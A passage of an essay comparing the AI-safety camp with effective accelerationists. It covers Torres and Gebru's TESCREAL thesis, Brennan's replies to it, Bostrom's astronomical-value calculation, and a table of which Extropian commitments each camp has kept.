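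Buterin's rule combines More's preferred remedy with a pause, and its idea of choosing which technologies to speed up is close to Bostrom's 2002 concept of differential technological development. The rule works best for technologies with one obvious use. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether defender or attacker, and a general-purpose AI can do thousands of such jobs. The rule is therefore easier to apply to vaccines than to the next large AI model, which the camps are arguing over.

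### The TESCREAL thesis

Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru think the two camps belong to one family. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism, and longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres describes e/acc as a variant of TESCREAL in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across, with e/acc an inch from effective altruism and both about three feet from AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and worker exploitation.

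Torres's best evidence is that longtermists and e/acc have similar distant goals. The longtermist William MacAskill writes that if future people are well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Guillaume Verdon of e/acc wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. Both worry about stagnation and want to settle space. Verdon complains that longtermists are too attached to humanity's present form, and Torres responds by quoting the longtermist Toby Ord, who thinks that preserving humanity for ever as it is now could squander its potential.

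Torres also thinks the bundle helped start the race for AGI. R. U. Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, questioned Torres about this in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (2023). Torres pointed to DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis attended transhumanist conferences. Shane Legg, another co-founder, spoke at singularity conferences and received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute after finishing his doctorate. These ties are good evidence about how DeepMind began. But Torres names profit as the other cause of the race, and it is hard to say what a company interested only in profit would now do differently.

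If the thesis is right, people in both camps should be willing to sacrifice those alive today for much larger numbers later. Torres relies on a calculation by Bostrom, which Sirius quotes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future will contain 10⁵² digital lifetimes. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The figures as quoted give even more:

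10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Anyone who acted on this could justify almost any harm to people now alive.

### Shared premises and separate beliefs

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that hardly anyone acts on it. People who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial, so their concern doesn't depend on multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by trillions of lives. Effective altruists also spend money on malaria nets, and their careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, advises against harmful jobs. Bostrom himself left future generations out of his 2026 paper on timing.

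Brennan accepts part of the thesis, arguing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants could spread across the stars. The label helps outsiders see these shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as their support for elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who shares the assumptions as a believer in all seven ideologies.

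People who don't fit are easy to find. *Not Very Anti-Death* (jefftk, 2012) describes Yudkowsky's transhumanist hatred of death, which jefftk, an effective altruist, doesn't fully share. Sirius told Torres that when he edited *h+*, around 2007 to 2010, transhumanists mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements. He said he hardly heard of sacrificing people for imaginary descendants, and that many of the people he met were ordinary liberals. Torres said this sounded right, and that interest in huge future populations had grown during the 2000s.

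Torres also told Sirius that TESCREAL was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements, which Torres thinks have become the most influential. That makes it a poor guide to what a typical transhumanist believes, though it could still describe powerful people accurately. When Sirius doubted that most people in Silicon Valley boardrooms accept the whole bundle, Torres agreed that many wouldn't use the word "transhumanism", but suspected that they held similar views without the labels.

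How close these people are to one another also depends on the question. Torres groups them by their hopes for the far future, which can't predict their positions on current policy. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. On the policy that divides the two camps, Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than either is to Verdon. Andreessen groups people differently again. Fortune reports that he attacks tech ethics and "trust and safety", and existential risk is on the same list, so he puts Gebru and Bostrom on the same side.

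In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White makes the simpler charge that effective altruism and e/acc both put a thin layer of philosophy over what the industry wanted to do anyway. This may explain a company that invokes safety while it races for AGI, but it doesn't explain Soares, who is asking governments to forbid the industry's most ambitious project.

### What each camp has kept

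Another way to judge the claims is to compare each camp with five things most Extropians wanted. Four come from the Extropian Principles, and the fifth, life extension, was the movement's main personal hope.

| Commitment | Safety camp | Effective accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | Keeps it. Yudkowsky wants healthy life without an upper limit. | The founders mostly drop it. The *Notes* concern the growth of intelligence, not anyone's survival. Andreessen keeps part of it, since Fortune reports his hope that AI will cure illnesses. |
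| Self-direction | Keeps it for changes to oneself and drops it for building superintelligence. Brennan describes Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite pause. | Reinterpret it. In the *Notes*, freedom to experiment matters because it keeps civilisation adaptable. |
| Open society | Reinterprets it to allow strict control of one technology. Truthdig describes the demand for government regulation. | Keep the older principle of spontaneous order. The founders reject control from above in the *Notes*. |
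| Rational thinking | Keeps it. Brennan describes the rationalists' efforts to form true beliefs. | Reinterpret it. The founders argue from physics in the *Notes* but also ask for "faith" in adaptation. |
| Expansion | Keeps it for later. Truthdig quotes MacAskill's moral case for settling space. | Keep it and make it central. In the *Notes*, intelligence leaves biology behind to reach the stars. |

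The safety camp has kept more of the Extropians' goals and less of their trust in leaving people free to pursue them. The founders of e/acc have done roughly the opposite, but they defend freedom because it helps civilisation to grow, whereas More thought people should run their own lives whether or not it did. The two views would conflict over a community that chose to live without new technology, because More's principle would protect that choice even if it wasn't useful to growth, and theirs would not.

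The entry for open society is the hardest to settle. When the founders of e/acc ask for faith in an unplanned process, they are defending spontaneous order, the principle that More replaced with open society in 1998. But the worldwide authoritarian regime that More expects a ban to require would not be an open society either. A ban passed by elected legislatures and applied equally to every company is compatible with the rule of law, but an airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty is much harder to defend on that basis.

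The result also depends on which commitments the table includes. The 1998 Principles also list perpetual progress, practical optimism and intelligent technology, and accelerationists would do better on those. Many people who don't want greatly extended lives still value rational thinking and an open society, so keeping those two commitments isn't strong evidence of an Extropian inheritance.

Life extension is more distinctive, and the founders of e/acc differ most from the Extropians on it. Other people interested in e/acc's ideas needn't agree with the founders. One participant in the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought climbing the Kardashev scale would be cool but didn't consider it the greatest good, and would refuse to be uploaded without first personally testing synthetic neurons in a reversible way.
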